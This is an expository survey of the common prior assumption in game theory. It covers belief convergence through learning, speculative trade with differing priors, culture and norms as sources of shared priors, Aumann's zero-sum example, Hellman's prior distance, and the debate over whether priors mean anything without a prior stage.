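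The condition fails if one person is certain that the chance of heads is 0.30 and the other that it is 0.75. Each will attribute any result to luck, so they will always disagree about the next toss. It also fails, less obviously, if Bob gives a probability of 1/10 to the coin being exactly fair, while Ann spreads her probability smoothly and so gives zero to any exact value. If the coin is fair, both of their estimates for the next toss will approach 1/2, but Bob will become nearly certain that the coin is exactly fair, while Ann's probability for this will stay at zero.

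### How much data is enough?

Ann and Bob's estimates get closer but don't become equal. Even after 100 tosses, they could make a small bet on the next one that both expected to profit from, which people with a common prior could not do. How close their probabilities are also depends on the question. By then they differ by about one percentage point on the next toss, but Ann thinks there is about a 48% chance that the coin's probability of heads is above 0.7, and Bob thinks there is about a 59% chance. QuantEcon simulates a skeptic and an optimist, with priors Beta(1, 8) and Beta(8, 1), who watch 600 tosses of a coin whose chance of heads is 0.65. They also end up about one point apart on the next toss, but they still differ by 23 points on another event about the future.

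People also cannot always collect more data. The two historians have only one letter. They could treat it as one of many similar letters and learn from those, but they may disagree about which letters are similar. Hédoin points out that even for natural events that repeat, people's probabilities converge only if they believe that the underlying causes are stable. If Bob suspects that somebody swapped the coin halfway through, he will learn less from the early tosses than Ann does.

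Morris (1995), in *Speculative Investor Behavior and Learning*, replies to the argument that learning justifies common priors. He accepts that experience may have removed unexplained differences in belief about some processes. But he argues that people are still learning, partly because new kinds of events keep occurring, and nobody can work out their probabilities from the past. His main example is a company selling shares to the public for the first time.

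In his model, a share pays $1 or nothing each period, and the chance of a payment is fixed but unknown. One trader uses the uniform prior, like Ann, and the other uses Beta(1/2, 1/2), which the statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed for cases of ignorance. Both think the first dividend is 50% likely. If it is paid, the first trader's estimate rises to 2/3 and the second's to 3/4. If it isn't, their estimates fall to 1/3 and 1/4. So the second trader will value the share more than the first does if the dividend is paid, and less if it isn't. Whoever holds the share can expect to sell it to the other in one of these cases, so it is worth more than its dividends. Morris calculates that at an interest rate of 5%, the price would be 8% higher than either trader thinks the dividends are worth. The result depends on his assumption that traders cannot sell shares they don't own.

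A difference between two priors that both represent ignorance can therefore have a noticeable effect, even if the traders agree at the start and will agree in the end. Morris also cites the economist Jay Ritter's finding that newly offered shares did worse than the market by an average of 17% over three years. The shortfall was 34% for companies less than a year old and 4% for those over twenty years old. We should expect this pattern if shared experience gradually removes disagreement, but it doesn't prove that different priors were responsible, because young companies differ from old ones in other ways. Morris accepts that the pattern is consistent with the learning defense, which then supports a common prior about old companies but not about new ones.

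### Why disagreement can last forever

In the coin example, Ann and Bob know how the evidence relates to what they want to learn. Acemoglu and colleagues ask what happens if people are slightly unsure of that relationship. They observe that economists with different opinions often read the same estimate differently, because someone who doubts that an effect exists is more likely to blame the data or the method.

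Suppose Ann gives a probability of 1/3 to a policy's being effective, and Bob gives it 2/3. They will read an endless series of studies, each of which is either favorable or unfavorable. If both were sure that 70% of studies come out favorable when the policy works and 30% when it doesn't, they would both learn the truth. But suppose neither is quite sure how accurate the studies are. Ann is 99% confident that between 69.5% and 70.5% of them will be right. Bob is 99% confident that between 71.5% and 72.5% will be. Each gives the remaining 1% to the possibility that the studies have nothing to do with the truth, in which case any share of favorable results is equally likely. In the long run, they will believe the following:

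| Share of favorable studies | Ann's probability that the policy works | Bob's probability that the policy works |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | almost 1 | 2/3 |
| 30% | almost 0 | 2/3 |
| 72% | 1/3 | almost 1 |
| 28% | 1/3 | almost 0 |
| Outside both people's ranges | 1/3 | 2/3 |

If the share is 70%, Ann concludes that the studies are accurate and the policy works. Bob, who expected 72% or 28%, concludes that the studies are worthless and keeps his prior. Their probabilities that the policy works differ by at least 1/3 whatever the studies show. Before reading any studies, Ann is about 99% sure that she will learn the truth and Bob won't, and Bob is equally sure of the reverse.

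This doesn't contradict Blackwell and Dubins, whose theorem is about future observations. Ann and Bob will agree about what share of future studies will be favorable, but they will still disagree about what that share means, however many studies they see.

People do come to doubt evidence that is too far from what they expected, though it is hard to imagine anyone treating 72% as proof and 70% as noise. Acemoglu and colleagues imagine a university president who has heard that a certain journal publishes only exceptional work. Three papers in it would impress her, but two thousand would make her doubt what she had heard. Acemoglu and colleagues also prove that however sure two people are about how signals relate to the truth, some arbitrarily small amount of uncertainty would make both nearly certain of lasting disagreement, even if they expect the same accuracy.

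Not all small uncertainty has this effect. In their main example, long-run agreement survives if a person's probabilities fall very fast as we move away from the accuracy she expects, as in a normal distribution, but not if they fall more slowly, as in a Pareto distribution. They also show that if the uncertainty is small enough, people's beliefs come close together and stay close for a long time before they separate. People read only a finite number of studies, so this long period of closeness may matter more in practice than the eventual separation. The result therefore refutes the claim that learning guarantees agreement, but people who have learned together may still agree for long enough to suit economists' purposes.

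### Agreement before and after learning

The CPA concerns what players believe before they receive private information, whereas the learning theorems concern what people believe after long shared experience. We can connect them by starting the model after the shared learning but before the private information. Ann and Bob's posteriors after a thousand tosses can then serve as their priors for a game that depends on the next toss. They need not have agreed before the first toss, so learning supports a common prior for a particular game but not the Harsanyi doctrine.

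But nearly equal priors can lead to very different posteriors. Suppose two doctors have treated the same patients for years and agree about all the common symptoms. Both think that one patient in a thousand will have a certain combination of symptoms, which neither has ever seen. One thinks that 90% of patients with this combination have a certain disease, and the other thinks that 10% do. If this is their only disagreement, their probabilities for any event concerning the next patient differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point. But if they learn that the patient has the combination, their probabilities that the patient has the disease will differ by 80 percentage points. Private information in a game often concerns such unusual cases, where shared experience helps least.

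Experience also teaches players little about moves that nobody makes. Acemoglu and colleagues note that players in a game with several stages may never learn what would happen in parts of the game they don't reach. If every shopkeeper on a street pays a gang for protection, none of them will find out whether the gang would burn down the shop of someone who refused. They may keep assigning different probabilities to this for as long as they all pay.

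### Norms and shared culture

Learning can make people's beliefs converge only if they are already alike in some ways, such as what they consider possible. *Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time*, a paper on learning in games, proposes "extra rational" restrictions on beliefs, based on what we know about human behavior and ideally on experiments. Culture is an obvious place to look for such restrictions. The economist Herbert Gintis, whom Hédoin quotes, called common priors "the product of common culture".

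Gintis holds that a social norm takes the place of the mediator who drew cards in the game of chicken. Suppose two drivers, Ann and Bob, reach a crossroads at the same time, with the same payoffs as in that game, and the local norm is that the car on the right goes first. Each is equally likely to be on the right, so before they arrive, both give a probability of 1/2 to Ann's driving on while Bob gives way, and 1/2 to the reverse. Each sees where the other is coming from, and neither can gain by breaking the norm as long as the other follows it. The norm therefore produces a correlated equilibrium in which each driver expects a payoff of 4.5.

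Hédoin builds a model in which membership of a community supplies the common prior:

1. Let E be the event that all the players belong to the same community. In every state in E the players have the same prior, and in other states their priors may differ.
2. Suppose E is common knowledge. We can then discard all the states outside E, and the players have a common prior over those that remain.
3. If they are also Bayes rational in all these states, Aumann's theorem applies.

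The second step needs common knowledge. If Ann and Bob come from the same town and meet abroad, each may recognize the other's accent without knowing whether the other has noticed. The model then doesn't guarantee that they will follow their town's custom.

The model assumes its most important step, that members of a community have the same prior. Hédoin acknowledges that one may ask how merely knowing that they belong to the same community could make people agree so closely. He also notes that common knowledge of membership may be too much to expect, because some philosophers and social scientists doubt that social life contains the fully public events it would require. In Lederman's example, Leo and Ulrich commonly know that they share a prior but still openly disagree, because the prior they share varies from state to state. So the players must commonly know which prior their community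 has, not only that it has one. A rule of the road can meet this requirement, but a vaguer sense of shared background probably can't.

Hédoin then replaces common priors with an assumption about how people reason, taken from Lewis's work on convention. Ann uses a standard she has learned, rather than logic alone, to infer from a red light that cars on the other road will drive on. She can rely on this inference only if other drivers use the same standard. Hédoin calls people *symmetric reasoners* if they use the same standards and believe this of each other. Suppose everyone sees the light and can tell that everyone else sees it, and the light indicates to each of them what they will all do. Then symmetric reasoners will all expect those actions, expect each other to expect them, and so on. Hédoin proves that a model with a common prior can represent these players if they also maximise expected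 payoff, even though none of them began with probabilities for anyone's actions. He admits that symmetric reasoning is a strong assumption and that its empirical importance is not yet established.

These accounts explain how people could come to have a common prior, but they give up the claim that rationality requires one. If Ann comes from a country where the car on the right goes first and Bob from one where the car on the left does, they may expect different things when they meet, and neither has reasoned badly. A defender of the Harsanyi doctrine could reply that Bob lacks information about Ann's country. But suppose they meet on a private road in a third country that has no rule, and each knows the other's country and its rule. Neither lacks information, yet neither reason nor either culture determines what they should expect.

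Hédoin accepts that this takes the common prior outside Bayesianism. Whether a group has a common prior becomes a factual question, and drivers may have one while investors do not. The answer also depends on the subject. Acemoglu and colleagues mention deep religious divisions within populations that have had the same experiences. Bidders for the right to drill in an oil field may all know how people in their trade behave at auctions, which may give them similar expectations about each other's bids. But they can't learn from the customs of their trade how likely the field is to contain oil, and economists who model such auctions usually assume a common prior about that too.

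## What is left of the theory if priors may differ?

Economists who cannot show that the bidders share a prior about the oil may still assume that they do, because the assumption makes the analysis easier. Aumann also valued the common prior assumption (CPA) for its convenience. He wrote that "all is not lost" without it, but that the results are "far less sharp". The economist Larry Samuelson went further in 2004, writing that different priors leave a theorist free to generate "virtually any outcome" (quoted in Hellman's *Almost Common Priors*).

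Morris says in his lecture slides *Trade and Information* that economists up to the 1960s treated all differences in belief alike, and that these differences seemed to explain a lot. With Harsanyi's model and the theories of unequal information that followed, economists learned to separate differences in information from differences in priors. Different priors then began to look like too easy an explanation. Saying that two sides went to war because each side's prior favored its own victory explains little more than saying that both like fighting.

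### Aumann's zero-sum game

Without a common prior, Aumann's theorem on correlated equilibrium yields only a *subjective correlated equilibrium*, in which each player's strategy is optimal given his own probabilities. To show how much weaker this is, Aumann used a game in which Bob pays Ann the amount in the table, or she pays him if the amount is negative.

| | Bob: left | Bob: middle | Bob: right |
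|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann: top** | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **Ann: middle** | −2 | 9 | −9 |
| **Ann: bottom** | −2 | −9 | 9 |

With a common prior, the only correlated equilibrium is top and left. Ann can guarantee herself at least 1 by always choosing top, so in equilibrium she must expect at least 1. Bob can guarantee that he pays at most 1 by always choosing left, so he must expect to pay at most 1. If they have the same prior, Ann expects to receive exactly what Bob expects to pay, so both amounts are 1. But if there were any chance that Bob would not choose left, Ann would get more than 1 on average by always choosing top. Bob must therefore be certain to choose left, and top is then Ann's only best action. Aumann found John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's classic argument for this solution extremely compelling.

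Now suppose Ann and Bob have the following priors, which give the other five outcomes a probability of zero.

| Ann's action | Bob's action | Bob pays Ann | Ann's prior | Bob's prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| middle | middle | 9 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| middle | right | −9 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| bottom | middle | −9 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| bottom | right | 9 | 1/3 | 1/6 |

If Ann's part is middle, her probability that Bob chooses middle is (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3. She expects 2/3 × 9 − 1/3 × 9 = 3 from middle, 2 from top and −3 from bottom, so she follows her part. If Bob's part is middle, his probability that Ann chooses bottom is also 2/3. He expects 3 from middle, 2 from left and −3 from right, so he follows his part too. The other two parts work the same way. Both players therefore expect to gain 3, although any gain to one is a loss to the other. Ann never chooses top, and Bob never chooses left.

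The players can be even more optimistic. If we change each 1/3 to 0.49 and each 1/6 to 0.01, both expect to gain 0.98 × 9 − 0.02 × 9 = 8.64, and nobody can win more than 9 in this game. Aumann reported that every two-player game without weakly dominated actions, meaning actions that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse, has a subjective correlated equilibrium in which both players expect nearly their highest possible payoff. Each such game also has one in which both players give a positive probability to every outcome, so no outcome could show that they had departed from it.

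### What rationality still rules out

Subjective correlated equilibrium is weaker than it needs to be. Brandenburger and Dekel show this with a game in which Ann does better by choosing up, whatever Bob does. Ann's payoff is listed first.

| | Bob: left | Bob: right |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: up** | 3, 0 | 1, 2 |
| **Ann: down** | 0, 4 | 0, 1 |

Suppose there are two states, and Ann learns which is true. She chooses up in the first and down in the second. Her prior gives the second state probability zero, so she expects to lose nothing by planning a bad choice there. Bob considers both states equally likely and expects 2 from left and 1.5 from right, so he chooses left. This is a subjective correlated equilibrium, yet Bob's choice depends on his belief that Ann may make a choice that is irrational for her.

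An a posteriori equilibrium excludes this case, because Ann's action must be optimal even in the state that her prior ruled out. The actions that remain possible are the *correlated rationalizable* ones. One finds them by deleting every action that is strictly dominated, meaning that some other action, or some random mixture of other actions, gives a higher payoff whatever the other players do. One then deletes any action that is strictly dominated in the smaller game that remains, and repeats this until no dominated action is left. In the game above, down is deleted first. Right is then better than left, so only up and right survive. In the prisoner's dilemma only defecting survives, and neither result depends on anybody's prior.

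Each round of deletion corresponds to a further level of knowledge. Tan and Werlang (1988), in *The Bayesian Foundations of Solution Concepts of Games*, show that a rational player will choose an action that survives one round, a rational player who knows that everyone is rational will choose one that survives two, and so on. Under common knowledge of rationality, players therefore choose actions that survive every round. Common knowledge of rationality rules out no other actions, because each surviving action is optimal under some beliefs that are consistent with that common knowledge.

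The word "correlated" matters only with three or more players. In another of Brandenburger and Dekel's games, Carol can bet that Ann will choose up, that Ann will choose down, or that Ann and Bob will match (up with left, or down with right). A correct bet on Ann's choice pays 1, and a correct bet on a match pays 0.7. If Carol thinks that the two matches are equally likely and nothing else is possible, betting on a match is best, with an expected payoff of 0.7 against 0.5 for either other bet. But if she thinks that Ann and Bob choose independently, a match is never more likely than Ann's likelier action, so she should bet on that action. Correlated rationalizability therefore allows the bet on a match. The original version of rationalizability, proposed by Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce in 1984, does not, because it requires players to believe that the others act independently.

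In Aumann's zero-sum game, no action is deleted. Ann's middle is her best reply to Bob's middle, Bob's middle is his best reply to Ann's bottom, Ann's bottom is her best reply to Bob's right, and Bob's right is his best reply to Ann's middle. Ann's top and Bob's left are best replies to each other. Common knowledge of rationality alone is therefore consistent with any pair of actions in this game.

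The theory can still tell us a great deal about other games, including some about trade. *Rationalizable Trade* (Morris and Skiadas, 2000) compares two. In the first, two people each draw an envelope containing between one and ten dollars, look inside, and may offer to swap. Somebody with $10 will refuse, so somebody with $9 has nothing to gain and will refuse too, and the argument continues down to $1. In the second, each person looks at a playing card and decides whether to put $10 into a pot. If both do, the first person takes the pot if the colors match, and the second takes it if they differ. Here each can have a reason to play, by the same kind of cycle as in the zero-sum game.

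For trades with finitely many signals, in which exactly one person gains in every case, Morris and Skiadas prove that common knowledge of rationality rules out trade if and only if the pattern of winners contains no cross like the one in the card game, where the first person wins on red–red and black–black and the second wins otherwise. They assume that people refuse a trade from which they expect nothing. The result does not depend on the sizes of the gains, the players' attitudes to risk or the probabilities, so long as each person considers every combination of signals possible. So even with complete freedom over priors, common knowledge of rationality rules out trade in the envelope game but not in the card game.

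### Free priors and free tastes

Morris replied to the argument for convenience in his 1995 paper. Economists allow utility functions to differ from person to person, and he thought this no less arbitrary than allowing priors to differ. He cites theorems from the 1970s by Hugo Sonnenschein and Gérard Debreu, which show, roughly, that if consumers may have any ordinary tastes and any possessions, their total demand for goods can respond to prices in almost any way. Economists did not conclude that all consumers must have the same tastes. Morris also cites a 1977 article in which Gary Becker and George Stigler urged economists to explain behavior without appealing to differences in taste, since such explanations are too easy to give. That may be good advice, but it is not evidence that people have the same tastes, and the corresponding advice about priors is not evidence that they have the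 same priors.

The comparison isn't perfect. Aumann fixed both players' payoffs in the zero-sum game, and freedom over priors still made nearly anything possible. But Ann and Bob disagree there only about each other's choices, and nothing outside the game limits what they may think about those. If two grain traders disagree about the harvest, an economist can consult weather records, ask the traders for forecasts, and look at their earlier ones to settle on their priors before working out what they will trade. A theory with different priors can then make predictions that turn out to be wrong, so it can be tested.

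### Models in which priors differ

Aumann himself named a "notable exception" to economists' reliance on common priors, a 1978 article by Michael Harrison and David Kreps on stock-market speculation. In their model, traders disagree permanently about how likely a company is to pay dividends.

A share pays either $1 or nothing each year, and a dollar next year is worth 75 cents now. After a year without a dividend, optimists about recovery put the chance of one next year at 1/2, and optimists about success put it at 1/3. After a year with a dividend, the first group puts the chance of another at 1/3 and the second group at 3/4. The table gives the value each group places on holding the share forever, and the market price if the traders are rich enough to buy all the shares and cannot sell shares they don't own.

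| | After no dividend | After a dividend |
|---|---|---|
| Value to optimists about recovery | $1.33 | $1.22 |
| Value to optimists about success | $1.45 | $1.91 |
| Market price | $1.85 | $2.08 |

The share price is always higher than anyone thinks the dividends are worth. After a year without a dividend, the group more optimistic about recovery buys. They value a share at 0.75 × [1/2 × $1.85 + 1/2 × ($1 + $2.08)] = $1.85, because they plan to sell to the other group as soon as the company pays a dividend. After a dividend, the other group buys for a similar reason. The traders disagree about how often dividends will come, but they agree on the price when one does, and this is enough to determine the price and who will hold the shares.

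One fair criticism of permanent disagreement is that people who watched the company for fifty years would notice which group was right. The Morris model of newly offered shares avoids this problem because its traders learn, so the extra value from resale disappears as evidence accumulates.

Priors can also differ without affecting a prediction. The grain traders in the second section disagreed about the harvest but agreed about what each crop report meant. Suppose they all think that a favorable report is four times as likely before a good harvest as before a bad one. The report then quadruples every trader's odds on a good harvest, so the price of a claim that pays $1 after a good harvest also quadruples relative to the price of a claim that pays $1 after a bad one. Milgrom and Stokey proved more generally that the change in relative prices does not depend on the traders' possessions, preferences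 or prior beliefs.

In *Trade with Heterogeneous Prior Beliefs and Asymmetric Information*, Morris (1994) studies what traders must agree about if news is to cause no trade. An allocation of goods may be efficient, leaving no room for improvement, before anyone has private information, once each person has his own, or after everyone's has become public. Morris shows how each kind of efficiency depends on the traders' priors, and uses this to find conditions on beliefs that are necessary and sufficient for a no-trade theorem in different trading environments. With conditions like these, an economist can work out which kinds of disagreement could cause trade in the market she is studying.

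Other models predict who will buy. In *Disagreement, Information, and Trade*, people with different priors and private information bet against each other, and the direction of trade depends on their disagreement rather than their information. If Ann would value a share more highly than Bob after seeing the same evidence, we should expect her to be the buyer, even when only Bob has heard good news.

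Liang (2018), in *Games of Incomplete Information Played by Statisticians*, limits priors by the data that people have seen. Her players all see the same data but may learn from it in different ways, and they are commonly certain only that everybody's beliefs match the predictions of some rule in a given class. If the class contains one rule, the players have a common prior. The two rules for ignorance that Morris gave his traders produce noticeably different estimates after one payment, but after 70 payments in 100 periods the estimates are 0.696 and 0.698. A theorist using a class of these two rules would have considerable freedom in modeling a new company but almost none in modeling an old one.

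Models with different priors can also represent the open disagreements that seemed to count against the CPA. In Sethi and Yildiz's *Public Disagreement* (2009), people have different priors and private information, and they announce their beliefs until these become public. When their priors are correlated, all the private information eventually comes out, but they may still disagree. So lasting disagreement in this model need not mean that anyone has failed to learn from the others.

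### How far from a common prior?

If small differences between priors had large effects, the common prior assumption would be a poor guide even when it was nearly true. Hellman measures how far people's beliefs are from having a common prior and shows that this distance limits the bets they can agree on.

1. Take each player's posteriors as given. Many priors could have produced them, since a posterior fixes the relative weights of the states within a cell but not the weight of the cell itself.
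2. For two players, find the prior that could be Ann's and the prior that could be Bob's that are closest to each other.
3. Add up the absolute differences between these two priors over all the states, and divide by two. The result, δ, is the *prior distance*. It is zero exactly when the players could have had a common prior.

Hellman proves that if nobody can win or lose more than $1 on a bet, it cannot be common knowledge that each party expects to gain more than δ dollars. With δ = 0, this is the familiar result that people with a common prior have no agreeable bet. He also shows that two people's probabilities for an event differ by at most δ if those probabilities are common knowledge.

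In Aumann's zero-sum game, the closest possible priors are the ones Ann and Bob have, with 1/3 and 1/6 in opposite places. They differ by 1/6 in each of four outcomes, so the distance between them is δ = 1/2 × 4/6 = 1/3. The stakes are 9, so it cannot be common knowledge that each expects to gain more than 3, and each expects exactly 3. Aumann's players are optimistic because their priors are far apart. If the distance were one in a million, the stakes would have to exceed a million dollars before it could be common knowledge that each expected to gain more than a dollar.

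People may have started with different priors even when δ is zero. In Hellman's example with eight states, Ann's prior gives 1/9 to each of the first six states and 1/6 to each of the last two, while Bob's gives 1/16 to each of the first four and 3/16 to each of the last four. Ann then learns whether the state is among the first three, the next three or the last two, and Bob learns whether it is among the first four or the last four. Each now considers the remaining states equally likely, as if both had started with a prior of 1/8 on every state, so they have no agreeable bet.

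The converse also holds, which limits how reassuring Hellman's theorem is. The two doctors in the last section had nearly equal priors because they disagreed only about patients with one very rare combination of symptoms. Once it is common knowledge that a patient has this combination, the distance between their beliefs is at least 0.8. Beliefs must be close in every situation that could become common knowledge, not just on average.

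Hellman also proves that further private information never increases the distance, and that enough of it always reduces the distance to zero. In the zero-sum game, it is enough for Ann to learn Bob's choice whenever her own part is middle. All the remaining posteriors are then consistent with a common prior of 1/15 for middle–middle, 2/15 for bottom–middle, 4/15 for bottom–right and 8/15 for middle–right, though neither player ever held it. Hellman suggests that some analyses could start from the point where the players have learned this much. This assumption is milder than the Harsanyi doctrine, but the extra information can change the game. For example, Ann would no longer choose middle if she knew that Bob had chosen right.

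An exact common prior is often a coincidence. Hellman (2007), in *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors*, shows that unless the two players' partitions have a certain total number of cells, the sets of beliefs with a common prior are so sparse that a slight change in a posterior can destroy it. His results on distance are more useful to economists than the CPA itself, because many economists only need a common prior to be nearly right where it matters.

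### Different priors or mistakes?

So far, the players with different priors have processed their information correctly. Brandenburger, Dekel and Geanakoplos (1992), in *Correlated Equilibrium with Generalized Information Structures*, consider players who have a common prior but make mistakes in processing their information. Ann and Bob each show heads or tails. Ann wins $1 from Bob if the coins match, and he wins $1 from her if they differ. Both players know the probabilities of the six possible states.

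| State | Probability | Ann shows | Bob shows | Winner | States Ann considers possible | Ann expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/5 | heads | heads | Ann | 1 | $1 |
| 2 | 3/20 | heads | tails | Bob | 1, 2 | $1/7 |
| 3 | 3/20 | heads | tails | Bob | 1, 3 | $1/7 |
| 4 | 3/20 | tails | heads | Bob | 4, 6 | $1/7 |
| 5 | 3/20 | tails | heads | Bob | 5, 6 | $1/7 |
| 6 | 1/5 | tails | tails | Ann | 6 | $1 |

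Bob's cells are {1, 4, 5} and {2, 3, 6}, and he makes no mistakes. He expects to win 20 cents in each cell, which is what he wins on average. Ann ignores bad news. In state 2 she should reason that she would know if the state were 1, so it must be 2 and she is about to lose. Instead she still considers state 1 possible. She makes the same mistake in state 3, so the chance of winning in state 1 keeps her hopeful in two states where she loses. She expects to gain in every state but loses 20 cents on average.

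Ann is like the man in the second section who ignored bad news. He and a rational partner could not agree to disagree about a probability, but they can still agree to bet, because a bet requires only that both expect to gain. Ann's expected gain is sometimes $1 and sometimes $1/7, so its size is not common knowledge, but it is always positive.

Brandenburger and colleagues prove that for every equilibrium of this kind, there is another without mistakes, but possibly with different priors, in which each player has the same choices and the same expected payoffs. They also prove the reverse, that any a posteriori equilibrium with different priors matches one with a common prior and mistakes. Errors in calculating conditional probabilities add nothing further, since errors about which states are possible can already reproduce their effects.

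Brandenburger and colleagues see this as a justification for using different priors to represent people who reason imperfectly. It also weakens the case for adopting the CPA for convenience. A theorist who explains open disagreement by bias, as Aumann did, and lets players have whatever biases the facts seem to require has as much freedom as one who does the same with priors. The CPA yields sharp results only when combined with the assumption that nobody makes mistakes, which few economists would defend as a description of people.

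### Is convenience a reason to believe it?

The CPA makes it easier to reach a conclusion, but this is no evidence that people have a common prior. If Ann thinks that Bob will choose middle with probability 2/3, she should choose middle in the zero-sum game, even if other people have compelling reasons to choose top. The CPA gives a more definite answer by assuming that she doesn't think this, which may or may not be true of her.

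A common prior also removes less freedom than the argument suggests. A theorist who must give everybody the same prior can still choose what private information they have. Lipman (2003) showed that if people's priors agree about which states are possible, a model with a common prior can reproduce their beliefs about the facts, their beliefs about each other's beliefs, and so on up to any finite level. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, as we saw, showed that people with a common prior could have produced almost any finite transcript of an argument. So if it is too easy to explain a war by choosing a suitable prior for each side, it is also too easy to explain it by choosing suitable private information. Either explanation is useful only if there is evidence for the priors or the private information apart from the war.

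But the argument from convenience does justify using a common prior in some models. An economist who wants to know how much a bidder's private survey of an oil field is worth should keep everything else equal, including the bidders' opinions before the survey, even if she doesn't believe those opinions really were equal. This isolates the effect of the survey. She can then work out the auction again with priors that differ as much as real oil companies' forecasts do. If the answer hardly changes, the common prior was a harmless simplification, but if it changes a great deal, the bidders' prior opinions matter as much as their surveys.

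## Does a prior mean anything if there was never a prior stage?

An oil company has an opinion about a field before surveying it, so an economist can ask what that opinion was. Many disagreements have no such starting point. The two historians from the first section, whom we'll call Ruth and Paul, disagree about whether a letter is a forgery, but they never had the same information. In the 1990s, economists argued about whether the common prior assumption (CPA) has any meaning in cases like this. Morris (2020), in *No Trade and Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs*, recalls a "vigorous debate" and points to a short 1998 comment by Faruk Gul and Aumann's reply that year.

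### From beliefs about beliefs to states

Ruth's belief hierarchy contains her beliefs at every level. Her first-order beliefs are her probabilities for the facts, such as whether the letter is a forgery. Her second-order beliefs are her probabilities for combinations of the facts and Paul's first-order beliefs, and the levels continue without end. Harsanyi thought that a complete description of people who are unsure of each other's beliefs would have to include all of them. His lottery over possible players replaced the levels with something simpler, but somebody still had to show that a set of states could represent any such hierarchy. Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir did this in 1985. Dekel and Gul, in *Rationality and knowledge in game theory*, describe the construction for two players:

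1. Start with the facts in question. A first-order belief is a probability distribution over them.
2. A second-order belief is a probability distribution over combinations of the facts and first-order beliefs. Build the third level from the second in the same way, and so on.
3. Discard any hierarchy that is incoherent. Ruth must be certain of her own beliefs, and her levels must match. If her second-order beliefs imply a probability of 0.3 for forgery, her first-order belief must also be 0.3.
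4. Discard the hierarchies of people who think that somebody might be incoherent, or that somebody might think so, and so on.
5. A state combines the facts with one of the remaining hierarchies for each player. A player's cell contains all the states in which she has the same hierarchy.

A theorem of the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov implies that Ruth's beliefs at all finite levels determine a single probability distribution over the facts and Paul's entire hierarchy. This distribution gives her posterior in each cell.

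A description that stops at an early level fits more than one situation. Suppose we record only that Paul doesn't know the letter's watermark is modern and that Ruth does. Dekel and Gul show that two models fit this record. In one, Ruth knows that Paul doesn't know, and in the other she thinks he may have noticed. An economist who picked either model would be adding to the record.

Statements about who knows what would never close this gap completely. Dekel and Gul report Aviad Heifetz's proof that, whatever length we allow for such statements, some pairs of different models agree on all of them. Probabilities work better because beliefs at the finite levels also determine the probability of common knowledge. A third historian, Clara, gives some probability to Ruth and Paul both knowing about the watermark, an equal or smaller one to their both knowing that they both know, and so on. The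 limit of these numbers is her probability that the watermark is common knowledge between them.

We can apply another of Dekel and Gul's examples to the letter. It has four states:

| State | Watermark | Ruth knows it is modern | Paul knows it is modern |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | modern | yes | yes |
| b | modern | yes | no |
| c | modern | no | yes |
| d | old | no | no |

The true state is a. Ruth's cells are {a, b} and {c, d}, and Paul's are {a, c} and {b, d}. A historian who knows the watermark is modern thinks it equally likely that the other knows or doesn't. A historian who doesn't know thinks the probability that the watermark is modern is 1/3.

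We can now read Ruth's hierarchy of beliefs from state a. She is certain that the watermark is modern. She thinks Paul is equally likely to be certain too or to think it only 1/3 likely. She also considers states a and b equally likely. In state a, Paul gives probability 1/2 to her knowing that the watermark is modern, and in state b he gives it 1/3. We could continue in the same way to any level.

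Neither historian thinks d is possible, since both know that the watermark is modern. The model needs d because Ruth thinks Paul may not know this, in which case he would think d possible. Lipman calls the worlds other than the actual one fictitious. Bonanno and Nehring's *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information* (1996) gives a starker example with two people and two states. One person is a game theorist who knows that his name is spelled Harsanyi. The other wrongly believes that it is spelled Harsaniy and that this is common belief between them. The model needs a state in which the name is spelled Harsaniy, which exists only in the second person's imagination.

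### A prior that nobody held

All of Ruth and Paul's posteriors come from a single prior, which assigns 1/5 to each of a, b and c and 2/5 to d. For example, Ruth's cell {c, d} has a prior probability of 3/5, so her posterior for c in that cell is 1/3. The model therefore satisfies the CPA. But neither historian thinks there is a 2/5 chance that the watermark is old, and perhaps neither ever did. If Ruth noticed the watermark years before she heard of Paul, there was never a time when she considered all four states possible.

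Gul's *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View* discusses two interpretations of models like this one and argues that neither supports Aumann's claim that equilibrium is an unavoidable consequence of the Bayesian view. Hédoin quotes the main passages. In what Gul calls the "hierarchy representation", the states only encode the players' present beliefs, and their priors are "artifacts of a notational device". In the "prior view", the players held their priors at a stage that "actually occurred at some previous time".

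Gul argues that we cannot interpret the CPA if the states only encode present beliefs. The usual argument for the CPA, the Harsanyi doctrine, concerns what rational people would think if they had no private information. But the numbers 1/5 and 2/5 don't describe what anybody thought without private information. An economist chose them to give Ruth and Paul the right posteriors. In a 1996 draft quoted by Bonanno and Nehring, Gul wrote that "we do not know what it is that we would be accepting" if we accepted the CPA.

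The conclusion of Aumann's theorem has the same problem. Suppose Ann and Bob play chicken without the mediator, and the three states that stood for the mediator's cards now only encode what the drivers think of each other. Both swerve. Ann thinks Bob is equally likely to swerve or drive on, so she expects a payoff of 4. By the theorem, the distribution that gives each state a probability of 1/3 is a correlated equilibrium, in which Ann's expected payoff is 5. But this is the average, weighted by the prior, of the 4 she expects when she swerves and the 7 she would expect if she had decided to drive on. Neither driver expects 5, and without a mediator nobody draws a card with probability 1/3. We can observe only that each driver swerved and that this was the best choice given the driver's own beliefs.

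Economists use one name for two conditions, which has made the problem harder to see. Morris followed Harsanyi in calling people's beliefs "consistent" if a single prior could have produced them. For people who actually held priors, this is a weaker condition than having the same prior, because it doesn't restrict what each person expected to learn. Ruth may once have been almost sure that she would notice a modern watermark, while Paul was less sure that she would. Their priors would have differed, but their present beliefs could still be consistent. Morris says it has since become standard to call consistency "the common prior assumption", perhaps starting with Yossi Feinberg's 1996 dissertation. Aumann's argument that people with the same information should agree is about priors that people might hold. If it is right, people who once held priors should now have consistent beliefs, but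 it is less clear why people who never held any should.

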